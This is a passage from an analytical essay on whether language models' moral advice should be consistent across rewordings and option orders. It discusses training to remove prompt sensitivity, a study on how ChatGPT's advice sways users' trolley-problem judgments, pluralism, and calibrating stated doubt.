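$$-\sum_a p_{\text{clean}}(a)\,\log p_{\text{changed}}(a)$$

where $p_{\text{clean}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{changed}}(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the clean prompt and the changed one. With many sampled answers as targets, the minimum comes when the two distributions are equal. The model would then refuse 55% of the time under both prompts, and its QF-C would be 1. Two of its answers would still conflict 49.5% of the time. The training would have removed the prompt sensitivity and left the indecision as it was.

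The result changes if the researcher samples only one answer per dilemma and the model learns it exactly. In 45% of such dilemmas, the model would learn the answer it had favoured less. It would then repeat that answer under every question form, so a random draw would look like a firm conviction.

Option order adds a further difficulty, because neither order is the clean one. If a model always picks the first option and the training treats the order with "refuse" first as clean, successful training will make the model refuse in both orders. Its verdict will then be perfectly consistent, but it will have been determined by how someone ordered the options.

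### Should moral advice be consistent?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement". Two weeks after ChatGPT was released in 2022, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they concluded that it had no firm moral stance. However, differences in wording and random sampling could each have contributed to the contradiction.

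They then showed each participant one of six answers before asking them to judge either the lever or the footbridge dilemma. Half the answers argued for the sacrifice. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others were led to believe it came from a moral adviser. As planned in advance, the researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source.

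The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge case the majority view depended on which advice participants had read. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Although 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, the judgments they thought they would have made still followed it. If the advice depends on incidental wording, users' resulting moral views partly depend on that wording too.

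This is a serious problem, but inconsistency didn't cause the influence. Each participant read only one answer, so none of them saw the contradiction. A ChatGPT that always argued for the sacrifice would also have persuaded people, all in the same direction. Suppose advice persuades one in ten users of whichever side it supports. The shifts largely cancel out across the population if it supports each side half the time, whereas a tenth of users move in the same direction if it always supports the same side.

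Pfeffer and colleagues raise this worry about o1-mini, which almost always gave the same answer to a question that divides people. Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct verdict for a model to match when reasonable people disagree. The *Nature* paper calls this the problem of pluralism and, according to UAB Reporter, suggests that different cultures may need different tests of moral competence. Some would go further and say that a model with millions of users should offer several defensible views instead of pressing one on everybody.

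Pluralism of that kind doesn't justify flips. If a model advises one user to refuse and another to assist because their options came in a different order, its answers include both defensible views, but each user sees only one. The difference also has nothing to do with the users' own values. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can adjust its moral outlook when asked, which only 13 of their 69 papers did. A model could pass that test and still give the same answer to every rewording of the same request.

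### Stating the doubt

A model could satisfy both camps by answering that the question is close and giving the reasons on each side. Every user would get the same answer, and it would contain more than one view. Krügel and colleagues similarly propose that a chatbot should decline to take a side and ideally offer arguments for both, along with a caveat. But they add that a model may fail to recognise everyday dilemmas, which are subtler than the trolley problem. Some of GPT-4o's "other" replies about the lever pointed out how complex the choice was, but such replies had almost disappeared in o1-mini.

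A model can be perfectly consistent by calling every question difficult, but that gives the user no information. Stated doubt is useful only if it is much more common on hard cases than on clear ones. After the training on arguments, Gemma 4 4B recognised ambiguity in 19.1% of the ambiguous scenarios and called only 0.5% of the clear-cut ones irresolvable. With four random examples in the prompt, the figures were 30.3% and 17.5%. The prompted version expressed doubt more often, but its doubt was a much poorer guide to which cases were hard.

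Researchers can train models to state their confidence accurately on factual questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning makes stated confidence less accurate, because rewarding only correct answers doesn't penalise guessing. The paper's method also rewards a model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

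That method requires known correct answers, and nobody can supply one for the mother's request. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), which treats accurate confidence as one form of consistency, notes that the model can't supply the correct answers itself.

A researcher could instead ask the model to predict how its verdicts would split if it answered many times, then compare the prediction with a sample of its answers to different forms of the question. If the two matched well, the child would at least learn that the same model might have given the opposite advice if asked again. The match wouldn't show whether the model is right about the mother, or whether its verdicts split because of moral uncertainty or the order of the options.
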